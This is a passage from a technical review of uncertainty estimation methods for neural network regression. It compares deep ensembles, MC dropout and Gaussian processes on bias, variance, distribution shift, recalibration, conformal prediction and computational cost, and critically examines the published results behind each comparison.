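Their main experiment uses the oscillating function from the first section, with noise of standard deviation x², which is 0.04 at x = 0.2 and 0.81 at x = 0.9. The noise is therefore low on the left, where the function is hard to learn, and high on the right, where it is simple. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below x = 0.4, so a training set of 100 has about 18 points to cover the more than seven oscillations there.

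On the left, a deep ensemble of ten networks did not recover the oscillations. The networks all smoothed the function in the same way, so the ensemble's spread stayed low. They also fitted the missed oscillations as noise, so the predicted noise was far above the true noise. More data improved the noise estimate on the right, but on the left it stayed too high, even with 500 points.

To find out how large the variance should have been, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. They call the resulting collection of predictions the reference distribution. The table gives the spread as the square root of their average variance, next to the average bias, both over the whole input range:

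| | Spread, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Spread, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| MC dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

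The average bias is larger than the spread for all three main methods. The Gaussian process (GP) improves least with more data, as expected, since its kernel has a single length scale for both halves of the function.

The last row does not fit the advice to treat the estimates as lower bounds, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a spread several times that of the reference distribution. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such large values to the sampled networks' failure to learn the function. If they are right, a spread can be too high as well as too low, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

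### One dataset, many seeds

The variance itself has two parts. With D for the training data and γ for the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, the law of total variance gives

Var f̂(x) = average over D of Var_γ f̂(x) + variance over D of the average over γ of f̂(x)

Epistemic uncertainty has a procedural part, which comes from randomness in training, and a data part, which comes from having only one particular training set. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), an early account of this split, estimates the procedural part by the variance of an ensemble. The members of a standard deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement includes none of the data uncertainty. The extreme case is a straight line fitted by least squares, which has only one solution. Every member of an ensemble of such lines is identical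 whatever its seed, although a new dataset would move the line.

Jiménez and colleagues measured how much of the variance was procedural and how much came from the data, using 1.2 million New York taxi trips with the logarithm of the duration as the output. They divided the trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The average variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. An ensemble trained on as many trips as one of these sets had a variance of 0.0083, close to the procedural part alone.

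So far this makes the ensemble's spread look too small. But the 0.0129 describes the prediction of a single network, and users of an ensemble rely on its average. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, give the variance of that average for M networks as

data variance + procedural variance / M

For the taxi data and five networks, the uncertainty of the average prediction, excluding bias, is 0.0052, less than the ensemble's spread of 0.0083. The spread measures only the procedural part of the uncertainty, which disappears from the average prediction as the number of networks, M, grows. Even without bias, a deep ensemble's spread can therefore understate the uncertainty of a single network and overstate that of the average prediction.

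### What bootstrapping adds

The bootstrap simulates new datasets by resampling the existing one. In its simplest form, each network trains on examples drawn at random with replacement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made deep ensembles worse, and in tests by Sluijterman and colleagues it often raised the prediction error by around 20%. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) adds that the variance between such networks includes the randomness of training, so it overestimates the variance that the bootstrap should measure.

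Sluijterman and colleagues keep the original ensemble and add a short second round of training:

1. Train each of five networks on the real data, and save a copy after 70% of the training.
2. Simulate new outputs at the training inputs from the network's own predicted means and noise variances.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of the training with the simulated outputs.
4. Average the squared differences between the networks and their retrained versions to estimate the data variance.

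The retrained network starts late, so it usually ends near the same solution, and the difference comes more from the new outputs than from a new random path. The ensemble's predictions do not change, but training takes 30% longer and estimating the uncertainty takes twice as many forward passes.

One study tested a new method for computing 80% confidence intervals for the true function f(x) on simulated versions of eight standard datasets. A model fitted to the real data served as f(x). Simulating 100 training sets for each dataset made it possible to measure coverage separately at every test input. On the concrete data, the new method's coverage typically missed the 80% target by 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for a standard ensemble, 39 for Concrete Dropout and 57 for the simple bootstrap. The new intervals were better than the standard ensemble's on seven of the eight datasets.

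The possible gain depends on the amount of data. On a protein structure dataset, the data part of the variance was larger than the procedural part below 5,000 training examples and was still considerable above that. On the taxi data, with about 12,000 examples and much larger networks, the procedural part was three times as large as the data part.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found that random seeds contributed more uncertainty than variation in the training data, in four classification tasks with images and text. They reweighted the training examples at random, without dropping any entirely, and trained an ensemble on each version. Reweighting contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much uncertainty as the seeds. They conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part, and suggest that training more networks may reduce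 uncertainty more than collecting more data. This is plausible for the variance of the average prediction, but training more networks does not reduce the bias.

Bootstrapping does not reveal the bias either. A line fitted to any resampled version of the parabola data is still near 0.34 at x = 0. Simulating outputs from the fitted curve also fails to reveal the bias, because the simulated data lack any detail the curve missed. At some inputs, Sluijterman and colleagues found a large shared bias and low coverage for both their method and standard ensembles. Resampling also cannot add data to a gap, and Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using their intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs. In the experiment on the oscillating function, bootstrapping did not even increase the spread, perhaps because each network received a sample only 60% as large as the full dataset.

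### Disagreement in larger networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that averaging reduces disagreement. If the predictions of single networks have variance v, the averages of separate groups of M networks have variance v/M. With 64 networks in each group, the standard deviation between group averages is one eighth of that between single networks. In a test with four noisy points from a sine curve, the averages of ten groups agreed more closely as Kirsch enlarged the groups, including between the training points.

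Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an ensemble internally. Its output sums the contributions of many units, so the differences between two wide networks may average out, as differences between members do in an ensemble. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree little.

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and widened their hidden layers by a factor of up to 128. Kirsch measured disagreement by mutual information, which is zero when all members give the same class probabilities. As the layers widened, mutual information fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on test digits and from 0.23 to 0.11 on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. Accuracy on the digits stayed near 98%. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes such a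 decline as commonly observed when capacity grows.

Kirsch then tried to recover the lost disagreement from one network, 64 times as wide as the smallest. The method searches for ten masks, each keeping some of the rows and columns of every weight matrix, and rewards masks that differ from one another and still give a low training loss. The ten resulting subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a search that rewards different masks is likely to produce disagreement even if the hypothesis is false. The subnetworks were also worse at detecting the clothing than the original network's class probabilities. With large pretrained image models, a simpler version that split the image into tiles had mixed results. Kirsch says none of this proves the mechanism.

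Kirsch also suggests, more speculatively, a link to the neural tangent kernel, arguing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. But these networks still differ after training because each keeps part of its random starting function. In the running example, those differences gave the infinitely wide ReLU ensemble its spread of 1.27 at x = 3.

Young proves that if the training objective completely determines the predictor, the ensemble members' disagreement collapses below the true model uncertainty. Otherwise, the size of the disagreement depends on the starting weights. In the linear model from the previous section, where the prior has standard deviation τ, starting weights with standard deviation α make the ensemble's variance wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², so the variance can be far too large or far too small.

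Disagreement between ensemble members sometimes declines slowly as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that disagreement falls as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size reduces it by between 17% and 37%. The part of the model uncertainty that does not appear as disagreement fell faster, so the ensembles captured a growing share of the total.

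### Graph networks that hardly disagree

The architecture can also keep disagreement small. A graph neural network makes predictions for linked nodes, such as points on a road network, and each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared single networks with ensembles of five on eight datasets. Four were regression tasks: traffic speeds (PEMS), two sets of linked nodes (Artnetviews and Chameleon), and an energy gap in molecules (QM9, reduced to 5% of its size).

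| Dataset | NLL, one network | NLL, ensemble | Root mean squared error, one network | Root mean squared error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS | 2.51 | 2.39 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 1.113 | 1.086 |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 1.215 | 1.132 |
| QM9 (5%) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.384 | 0.362 |

Except on PEMS, the ensembles typically assigned the test outcomes about 5% higher likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20% in earlier work on images. Even this gain came mostly from better predictions. When Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but left the disagreement between its networks out of the variance, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on Artnetviews and QM9 was almost the same. On both datasets, the variance due to disagreement was well below the predicted noise variance. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly the same results.

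On PEMS, a model that predicted the training average and a constant variance for every input had an NLL of 1.37, much better than the ensemble's. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes highest at the training nodes. A GP defined on the road network reached an NLL of 0.98, and its uncertainty increased away from the measured points. The task suited the GP because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and the nodes had no other informative features.

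The networks had not found the same weights. Averaging the weights of the members into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, so they had reached different solutions that compute nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues explain this by the smoothing that takes place when nodes combine their neighbours' values. They measure smoothness by the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two predictions. If the members fit the training nodes exactly and this sum is at most ρ on average, then

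total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here E_min is the smallest sum that a function fitting the training nodes can have, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

To illustrate the bound, take a chain of three nodes whose end nodes both have an observed output of 1, as in the running example, and let b be the prediction in the middle. The sum is 2(b − 1)², so E_min = 0 and λ = 2. If the sum averages at most 0.02, the variance of b is at most 0.01 and the spread at most 0.1. These limits hold whether the correct value in the middle is 1 or 5, so smoothness keeps the members' predictions close together however large their shared error is.

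The bound does not describe training, so it cannot explain all the results. A Bayesian network of the same type had an NLL of 1.32 on PEMS, far better than the ensemble's, although its advantage over the constant prediction was within the variation between runs. The largest gain from an ensemble came on Chameleon, where linked nodes often differ, which is consistent with the explanation.

### Low spread can still rank errors

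A user who wants to know which predictions to check first needs only the right order. Ranking by spread works if the bias tends to be large where the spread is large. The straight-line fit to x² shows both outcomes:

| Input x | Standard deviation over training sets | Size of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| 0.58 | 0.014 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 8.66 |

The standard deviation is largest at x = 3, where the prediction is least accurate, but it is more than 100 times too small there. Within the range of the data, the standard deviation is smallest at x = 0, although the line is most accurate at x = 0.58. The rank correlation between standard deviation and error is still 0.8, because a single comparison between inputs inside and outside that range can outweigh ranking mistakes among the inputs inside it.

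Some measured results show the same pattern, including Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests, described in the first section. As Kirsch's networks became wider, their disagreement about the clothing pictures halved, but the score for using that disagreement to tell clothing from digits rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. In another of Kirsch's tests, the ranking slowly got worse as 24 image networks were merged into larger groups. Two effects can't be separated in that test, because as the groups got larger, their number also fell, eventually to two.

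Ranking predictions by their estimated uncertainty fails when the models share an error on inputs similar to the training data. On the oscillating function, Jiménez and colleagues found that the bias was largely uncorrelated with the estimated model uncertainty. The ensemble's spread was low on the left of the input range, where its predictions were worst, and rescaling the spread could not correct the ranking.

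### A posterior is right relative to its model

A Bayesian can object that the bias-variance decomposition is the wrong way to analyse the error, because it fixes the true function and averages over possible datasets, whereas a posterior is conditioned on the observed data and treats the function as random. If f is drawn from the prior, then given the data f(x) has mean μ(x) and variance V(x), so the expected squared error of μ(x) is exactly V(x). The posterior variance therefore already includes the bias, on average.

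In the one-number example from the section on deep ensembles, with prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior mean is y/2 and the posterior variance is 1/2. For a fixed θ, the estimate y/2 has a bias of −θ/2 and a variance of 1/4, so its expected squared error is θ²/4 + 1/4. The average of this error over the prior is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the same as the posterior variance.

A correct posterior here has twice the variance that repeated datasets would show. The reference distribution of Jiménez and colleagues is therefore not the right standard for a posterior when data are scarce, and a Bayesian method that gives a larger variance is not necessarily wrong. With n observations, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1) and the variance across repeated datasets is n/(n + 1)², so their ratio approaches 1 as n grows. Jain and Bates prove a general version of this result for classification, in which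 a bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian one as data accumulate. They assume that the model contains the true function and that the data can identify the weights, and acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

The guarantee holds on average over the prior, so it offers little assurance for an untypical function. If θ is 3, the expected squared error is 2.5, five times the posterior variance. If the model excludes the true function, more data reduce the posterior variance without removing the error. A Bayesian who considers only straight lines and has 10,000 observations of x² will be almost certain of a value near 0.33 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

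The defence also applies only to methods that compute a posterior, and it is strongest for an exact GP with a well-chosen kernel. It does not cover MC dropout, or a deep ensemble without the added randomness described earlier. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) found that ensembles and posterior sampling gave similar uncertainty when the network was the right size for the true function. When the network was larger than necessary, posterior sampling captured additional uncertainty about weights that the data could not determine.

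The posterior cannot show whether a real function is typical of the prior. Held-out data can reveal an error that the models share, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias this way. In a gap in the data or beyond their range, there are no data to hold out, so only knowledge of the function itself can reveal such an error.

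## What comparisons under shift have found

A distribution shift, or shift, is a difference between training and test conditions. Researchers can create one by leaving part of the input range out of the training data, as Foong, Li and colleagues did with their gap splits. Most earlier comparisons of uncertainty methods for regression used random splits, which test only inputs similar to the training data, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared the methods under shift.

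### Seven engineering datasets

In the broadest comparison, from October 2026, Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven public datasets at three degrees of shift. With no shift, the test examples came at random from the same range as the training examples. Under soft shift, both sets covered the whole range of one variable, but unevenly. On most datasets, an example entered the training set with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5z)), where z is how many standard deviations the variable is above its average. This probability is 95% at z = −2 and 5% at z = 2.

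For five of the datasets, hard shift meant that the test range began where the training range ended. The heating-demand dataset, for example, used buildings with up to 25% glazing for training and buildings with 40% for testing. In the other two datasets, the training and test inputs overlapped, but their relation to the output changed. One covered jet engines with a new fault, and the other used air-quality sensor data up to November for training and data from the winter for testing.

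Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on the training conditions alone. Their deep ensemble had five networks, and their MC dropout used 100 passes at a rate between 0.05 and 0.3. Both also predicted a noise variance. The GP was exact for up to 2,000 examples and used 200 inducing points for larger sets. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for 95% intervals, with widths and errors as fractions of the output's range:

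| | GP | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, no shift | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coverage, soft shift | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Coverage in the worst subgroup, soft shift | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Coverage, hard shift | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Interval width, hard shift | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Root mean squared error, no shift | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Root mean squared error, hard shift | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.229 |

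Under hard shift, average coverage was between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always return an interval.

The ensemble's intervals covered fewer outcomes than those of MC dropout, even though they were wider and their widths had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the ensemble's errors. Judging by the table, the ensemble's predictions appear to have been too inaccurate for intervals of that width. For a well-calibrated method with the same uncertainty everywhere, half the width of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the root mean squared error. Under hard shift, half the average width divided by the average error is 1.3 for the GP, 0.7 for MC dropout and 0.6 for the ensemble.

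Coverage generally fell most where errors grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 77 combinations of method and dataset. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power-plant and jet-engine data but by a factor of 70 on the yacht-hull resistance data. Average coverage was 0.46 on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the two where the training and test inputs overlapped.

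The GP's advantage also depended on the kind of shift. On the air-quality data, its coverage was about 0.71, one of the two lowest among the methods. For any one input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range, so distance from the training data was almost no indication that the sensor's behaviour had changed.

### What the kernel choice did

The GP's average coverage of 0.70 combines very different results. On the naval propulsion data, a GP with a squared exponential kernel covered every test outcome, but its intervals were too wide to be useful, averaging 1.99 times the whole range of the output. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by validation on the training conditions, they selected a Matérn kernel in all five runs. The average width fell to 1.39 times the range, and coverage fell to 0.80.

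On the heating data, choosing the kernel in the same way raised the GP's coverage from 0.08 to 0.48. It raised the coverage of a recalibrated version of the GP from 0.25 to 0.72, the largest change. On the naval data, the recalibrated version's coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.54.

Validation on data like the training data did not show which choices helped and which did harm. Across all the tuned methods, improvement on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvement on test data without shift, and 0.04 with improvement under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several kernels or architectures when a model will have to extrapolate.

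They also ranked the methods by the Winkler score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses. The score is the width of the 95% interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. Among the 11 methods, MC dropout had an average rank of 4.9, the GP 5.7 and the ensemble 6.0. A statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods (p = 0.63), although with only seven datasets it could easily miss a real one.

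### Turbulence and a dropout rate of 0.1%

Grogan and colleagues chose a problem with only two inputs and no noise. Their models learned a formula for three coefficients of turbulent flow, so the correct answer can be calculated for any input. The formula changes form where a quantity D, calculated from the two inputs, changes sign. In one test the models trained only on inputs with D ≥ 0, and in the other only on those with D ≤ 0.

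The full training set had 80,000 points. The deep ensemble had 40 small networks, many more than the usual five. There was an exact GP with a squared exponential kernel, and an approximate one with a Matérn kernel and 1,000 inducing points. The NLL in the table is a total over the test points, in millions:

| | Error, trained on D ≥ 0 | NLL, trained on D ≥ 0 | Error, trained on D ≤ 0 | NLL, trained on D ≤ 0 |
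|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.018 | −3.6 | 0.028 | −4.4 |
| Approximate GP | 0.021 | −4.1 | 0.059 | 8.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | −5.9 | 0.041 | −5.5 |
| MC dropout | 0.043 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 22,610 |

All these root mean squared errors are far larger than those of models trained on the whole input range, which were 0.00002 for the exact GP, 0.0005 for the ensemble and 0.0008 for MC dropout. The exact GP was the most accurate model in both tests, but the ensemble had the best NLL.

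The ensemble's intervals were also the best calibrated. The miscalibration area compares stated and actual coverage at every interval level and runs from 0 (perfect) to 0.5. In the two tests it was 0.14 and 0.12 for the ensemble, 0.36 and 0.29 for the exact GP, and 0.49 and 0.44 for MC dropout. Grogan and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are the best method overall.

This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the scores appear to cover the whole input range, including the part the models trained on, so they also reward low uncertainty where predictions are accurate and don't measure performance on unfamiliar inputs alone. Second, an ensemble of 40 networks gives a much more precise estimate of the spread than one of the usual size. By the chi-squared formula for wide networks, the estimate from 40 is within about 22% of the true value in 95% of cases.

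The MC dropout results are much harder to interpret because the stated dropout rate is 0.1%. Each network had 963 adjustable parameters, which corresponds to three hidden layers of 20 units. With 60 hidden units, about 94% of passes (0.999⁶⁰) would switch off none of them and give identical predictions. If the spread came from 20 passes, it would be exactly zero about 30% of the time.

The variance formula for one hidden layer shows roughly how the dropout rate p affects the spread, which is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)). This factor is 0.032 at a rate of 0.001 and 0.33 at a rate of 0.1, so the spread is about ten times smaller at the lower rate for the same weights. Because the NLL divides the squared error by the variance, a tenfold reduction in the spread multiplies that term by 100. This could account for much of dropout's very high NLL.

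The low error suggests that the dropout rate was 0.1%, as reported, and not 0.1. In layers of only 20 units, switching off one unit in ten would probably have raised the error far above 0.0008. Grogan and colleagues' results therefore show that dropout with almost no randomness is badly overconfident, but they give little evidence of how dropout with a well-chosen rate would have compared with the ensemble.

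### Whether the spread keeps up with the error

An interatomic potential calculates the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Neural networks can approximate the slow quantum calculations that supply these energies, but simulations often produce arrangements of atoms that were absent from the training data. A tester can stretch or compress a crystal in small steps and track how the error and the spread of the predictions change as the inputs move away from that data.

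*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* compares four methods on diamond, graphite and graphene. The dataset had 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, with 90% used for training. The methods included networks with different random starting weights and MC dropout at a rate of 0.1, and each used 100 models or passes. Diamond was stretched or compressed by up to 10%, and graphite and graphene by up to 20%.

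As the models began to extrapolate, the spread rose, but more slowly than the error. Farther from the training data, it levelled off or fell while the error continued to grow. This happened with all four methods and all three materials. A graph neural network trained on the same data also gave overconfident predictions, and in some cases its spread levelled off too. A low spread can therefore mean that the arrangement of atoms is either similar to those in the training data or extremely different from them.

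Raising the dropout rate widened the uncertainty bands for stretched diamond, but under compression both the spread and the error barely changed. At a rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the energy curve and predicted almost the same energy at every spacing. The comparison did not include a GP.

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, added three kinds of uncertainty estimate to large potentials that other researchers had already trained, without retraining them. The first used the distance to the nearest training examples, the second used a small network that predicts a variance, and the third used the disagreement between several small output networks. On familiar materials, the estimates' rank correlation with the error was between 0.20 and 0.64.

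They then tested the estimators on seven datasets of how strongly molecules stick to surfaces. The correlations between uncertainty and error ranged from negative values, where larger errors tended to have lower uncertainty, to 0.76. A larger, more varied training dataset and a newer, better potential helped. With both, the output networks gave negative correlations on only one of the seven datasets, compared with four for the smaller training dataset and older potential. The results show that uncertainty can fail even at ordering errors under shift, but they do not rank the three main methods, because none of these estimators is a full deep ensemble or a standard GP.

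The problem also appears under milder shifts. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction at every point on a car's surface. The training set had 3,252 fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. They tested on 100 more fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, whose rear is similar, and 100 estate cars, whose rear is much blunter. The GP replaced the network's output layer and used the features the network had learned. The ensemble had five networks, and MC dropout used learned dropout rates and 20 forward passes.

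| | GP-based | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in pressure error, fastbacks to estates | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Growth in pressure uncertainty, fastbacks to estates | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Detection score, notchbacks | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Detection score, estates | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The detection score is the probability that a random car of the new type has a higher average uncertainty than a random fastback, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. No method detected notchbacks as unfamiliar. The ensemble detected estates best, but its error also grew most.

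A second test used the flow around airfoils at angles outside the training range. The factor by which uncertainty grew was only 0.70 times the factor by which error grew for the GP, and 0.77 times for MC dropout. A third test, on simulated car crashes, used designs that were not unusual. For two of the seven held-out designs, the GP-based model's error was 3.5 times its error on the other five, but its average uncertainty was the same.

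### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An engineer who can fall back on a slower simulation may only need to know which inputs to send to it. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this use on a network that replaces the molecular part of a fluid simulation. Its first stage compresses a flow field into 256 numbers and reconstructs it, and its second stage predicts the next moment in time. The training data described the swirling flow behind a cylinder. The table gives detection scores for the first stage alone:

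| Unfamiliar input | GP | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same flow, in a region far from the training regions | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.610 |
| A smooth flow between two plates | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| Random numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.649 |

With both stages in use, the GP still scored 1.000 on all three inputs, but the ensemble's scores fell to 0.541, 0.574 and 0.720. The drop probably comes from how this ensemble was put together, and has little to do with deep ensembles in general. The second-stage networks had all been trained with the same first-stage network, then were combined with other first-stage networks whose compressed numbers they had not been trained on. Ebert and colleagues suggest training each first-stage network together with its own second-stage network.

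The GP's perfect scores also depended on kernel settings that Ebert and colleagues chose by searching for those that best separated the familiar data from the unfamiliar test sets. An engineer does not have examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance, so the scores show how well a GP can do with the right length scale, but not whether an engineer could find it. The GP rated the smooth flow as more unfamiliar than random numbers. Ebert and colleagues warn that GPs may flag inputs on which the network would have predicted well.

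For MC dropout they used a rate of 0.001, the rate stated by Grogan and colleagues, because it hardly affected accuracy. They say this low rate is probably why detection was weak.

### Why the rankings differ

Each of the three methods comes first on at least one measure:

| Test | Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering data, hard shift | Coverage | GP | MC dropout | Ensemble |
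| Engineering data, hard shift | Winkler score | MC dropout | GP | Ensemble |
| Turbulence, both cases | Squared error | Exact GP | Ensemble | MC dropout |
| Turbulence, both cases | NLL | Ensemble | Exact GP | MC dropout |
| Estate cars | Detection | Ensemble | GP | MC dropout |
| Flow field, first stage | Detection | GP | Ensemble | MC dropout |

Some of the differences come from the measures used. The GP's wide intervals improve its coverage under hard shift, but the Winkler score penalises the extra width. Detection depends only on whether the uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, not on its size.

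The MC dropout results depend heavily on the dropout rate. In the two studies that used a rate of 0.001, dropout came last on every measure in the table. Lawal and colleagues chose among rates of 0.05 and above, and in their study dropout did better than the ensemble on both measures. The studies also differed in their data and networks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to treat the low-rate results as typical.

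The methods may also differ in what their uncertainty includes. On the estate cars, Tangsali and colleagues' 95% intervals covered 86% of the surface values with the GP, 67% with the ensemble and 48% with MC dropout. But only the GP had an additional output that learned the typical size of the remaining errors, and model uncertainty made up about a tenth of its standard deviation. The GP's better coverage is therefore mostly due to that output, which the other two methods could also have had.

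Finally, the ranking depends on how well each method's extrapolation suits the function. In one of Lawal and colleagues' runs on the heating data, the average demand at 40% glazing was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The ensemble continued the trend from lower levels of glazing and predicted 24.5, while the GP's mean turned back towards its prior mean and gave 21.9. The ensemble had the best Winkler score of all 11 methods on this dataset. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply above the training speeds, a recalibrated GP had the best score, although its intervals covered only 32% of outcomes.

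The order can change again if the engineer needs a single quantity computed from many predictions, such as a car's drag. Tangsali and colleagues first calculated the uncertainty in drag as if the errors at different surface points were independent, then calculated the drag separately for each network or pass. The second method gave a standard deviation about 1.1 times as large as the first for MC dropout, but 15 to 22 times as large for the ensemble. This suggests that each network in the ensemble tends to deviate in the same direction over large areas. Neither method ranked the errors in drag consistently.

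### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The simplest form of recalibration multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor s. If e is the error at a calibration point and σ the predicted standard deviation there, the factor is

s = √(average of e²/σ²)

After this correction, the root mean square of e/σ is exactly 1 on the calibration data. It removes a constant error in scale, which can be large. For Tangsali and colleagues' fastbacks, the factors were 1.2 to 1.4 for the GP, 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for MC dropout. On new fastbacks, all three methods then had coverage close to 95%:

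| | Fastbacks, before | Fastbacks, after | Notchbacks, after | Estates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-based | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MC dropout | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Under this mild shift the correction still worked well, particularly for the ensemble, but it could not change how much the uncertainties grew from one type of car to another. If a shift multiplies every error by a and every standard deviation by b, it multiplies the ratio of error to standard deviation by a/b, whatever the value of s.

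The correction failed on the airfoils at the unfamiliar angles, where the root mean square of e/σ was 4.7 for the recalibrated GP and 2.0 for recalibrated MC dropout. Dropout's smaller figure is not a clear advantage, because its predictions were already inaccurate. Its average relative error rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, while the GP's rose from 0.09 to 0.15. The GP's 4.7 is much larger than the average growth in its error and uncertainty would suggest, probably because points with large errors and very small standard deviations dominate an average of squared ratios.

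Multiplying the interval widths by a factor fitted on familiar data would probably not have helped Lawal and colleagues' ensemble much either, even though its widths ranked the errors well. Without shift, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered at least 92% of outcomes on every dataset. If the errors are Gaussian, raising coverage from 92% to 95% takes intervals 12% wider. Under hard shift, coverage would have to rise from 60% to 95%, which takes intervals 2.3 times as wide, and nothing in the familiar data indicates that they need to be that wide.

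Conformal prediction is a form of recalibration that doesn't assume Gaussian errors. One version divides each error on held-out data by the predicted standard deviation and takes a high quantile of these ratios. With 99 calibration examples, the 95% interval uses the 95th smallest ratio. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its ratio is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the interval contains the true value with at least 95% probability. This holds for any model, however poor, but only if the calibration and test examples are interchangeable.

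A shift breaks the condition behind the conformal coverage guarantee. In the engineering tests, conformal correction raised the GP's average coverage from 0.93 to 0.96 without shift and from 0.87 to 0.94 under soft shift. Under hard shift, it raised coverage only from 0.70 to 0.75 and made the intervals about a fifth wider. The guarantee can fail even without an obvious shift. When Lawal and colleagues took calibration examples from the same jet engines as the training examples, conformal intervals lost 2 to 6 percentage points of coverage on new engines.

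Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. The new example also receives a weight, and if that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite 95% interval is possible and the method returns none. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it returned no interval for 98% of the test examples. This is reasonable, because the calibration data contain no information about errors on such examples.

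The method's answers are not always reliable. On the concrete data it answered for 3% of the examples, and its intervals covered only 67% of those outcomes. On the jet engine data it answered for 63% of the examples, with 97% coverage. That coverage was not guaranteed, because weights based on the inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and output.

### Cost

An exact GP needs little computation on small datasets. Factorising its covariance matrix takes about n³/3 operations for n training examples, or about 50 million for the 525 in the concrete data. An ordinary computer completes this in a fraction of a second.

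The comparison reverses on the turbulence problem, where the GP needs more computation than the ensemble. With 80,000 examples, one factorisation takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, and fitting the kernel settings takes many factorisations. Training a network takes roughly six operations per weight and example on each pass through the data. With 963 weights per network and 1,000 passes, an ensemble of 40 would take about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations, a tenth of one factorisation. The GP also needs billions of operations to calculate the variance at one query, while the 40 networks together need fewer than 100,000.

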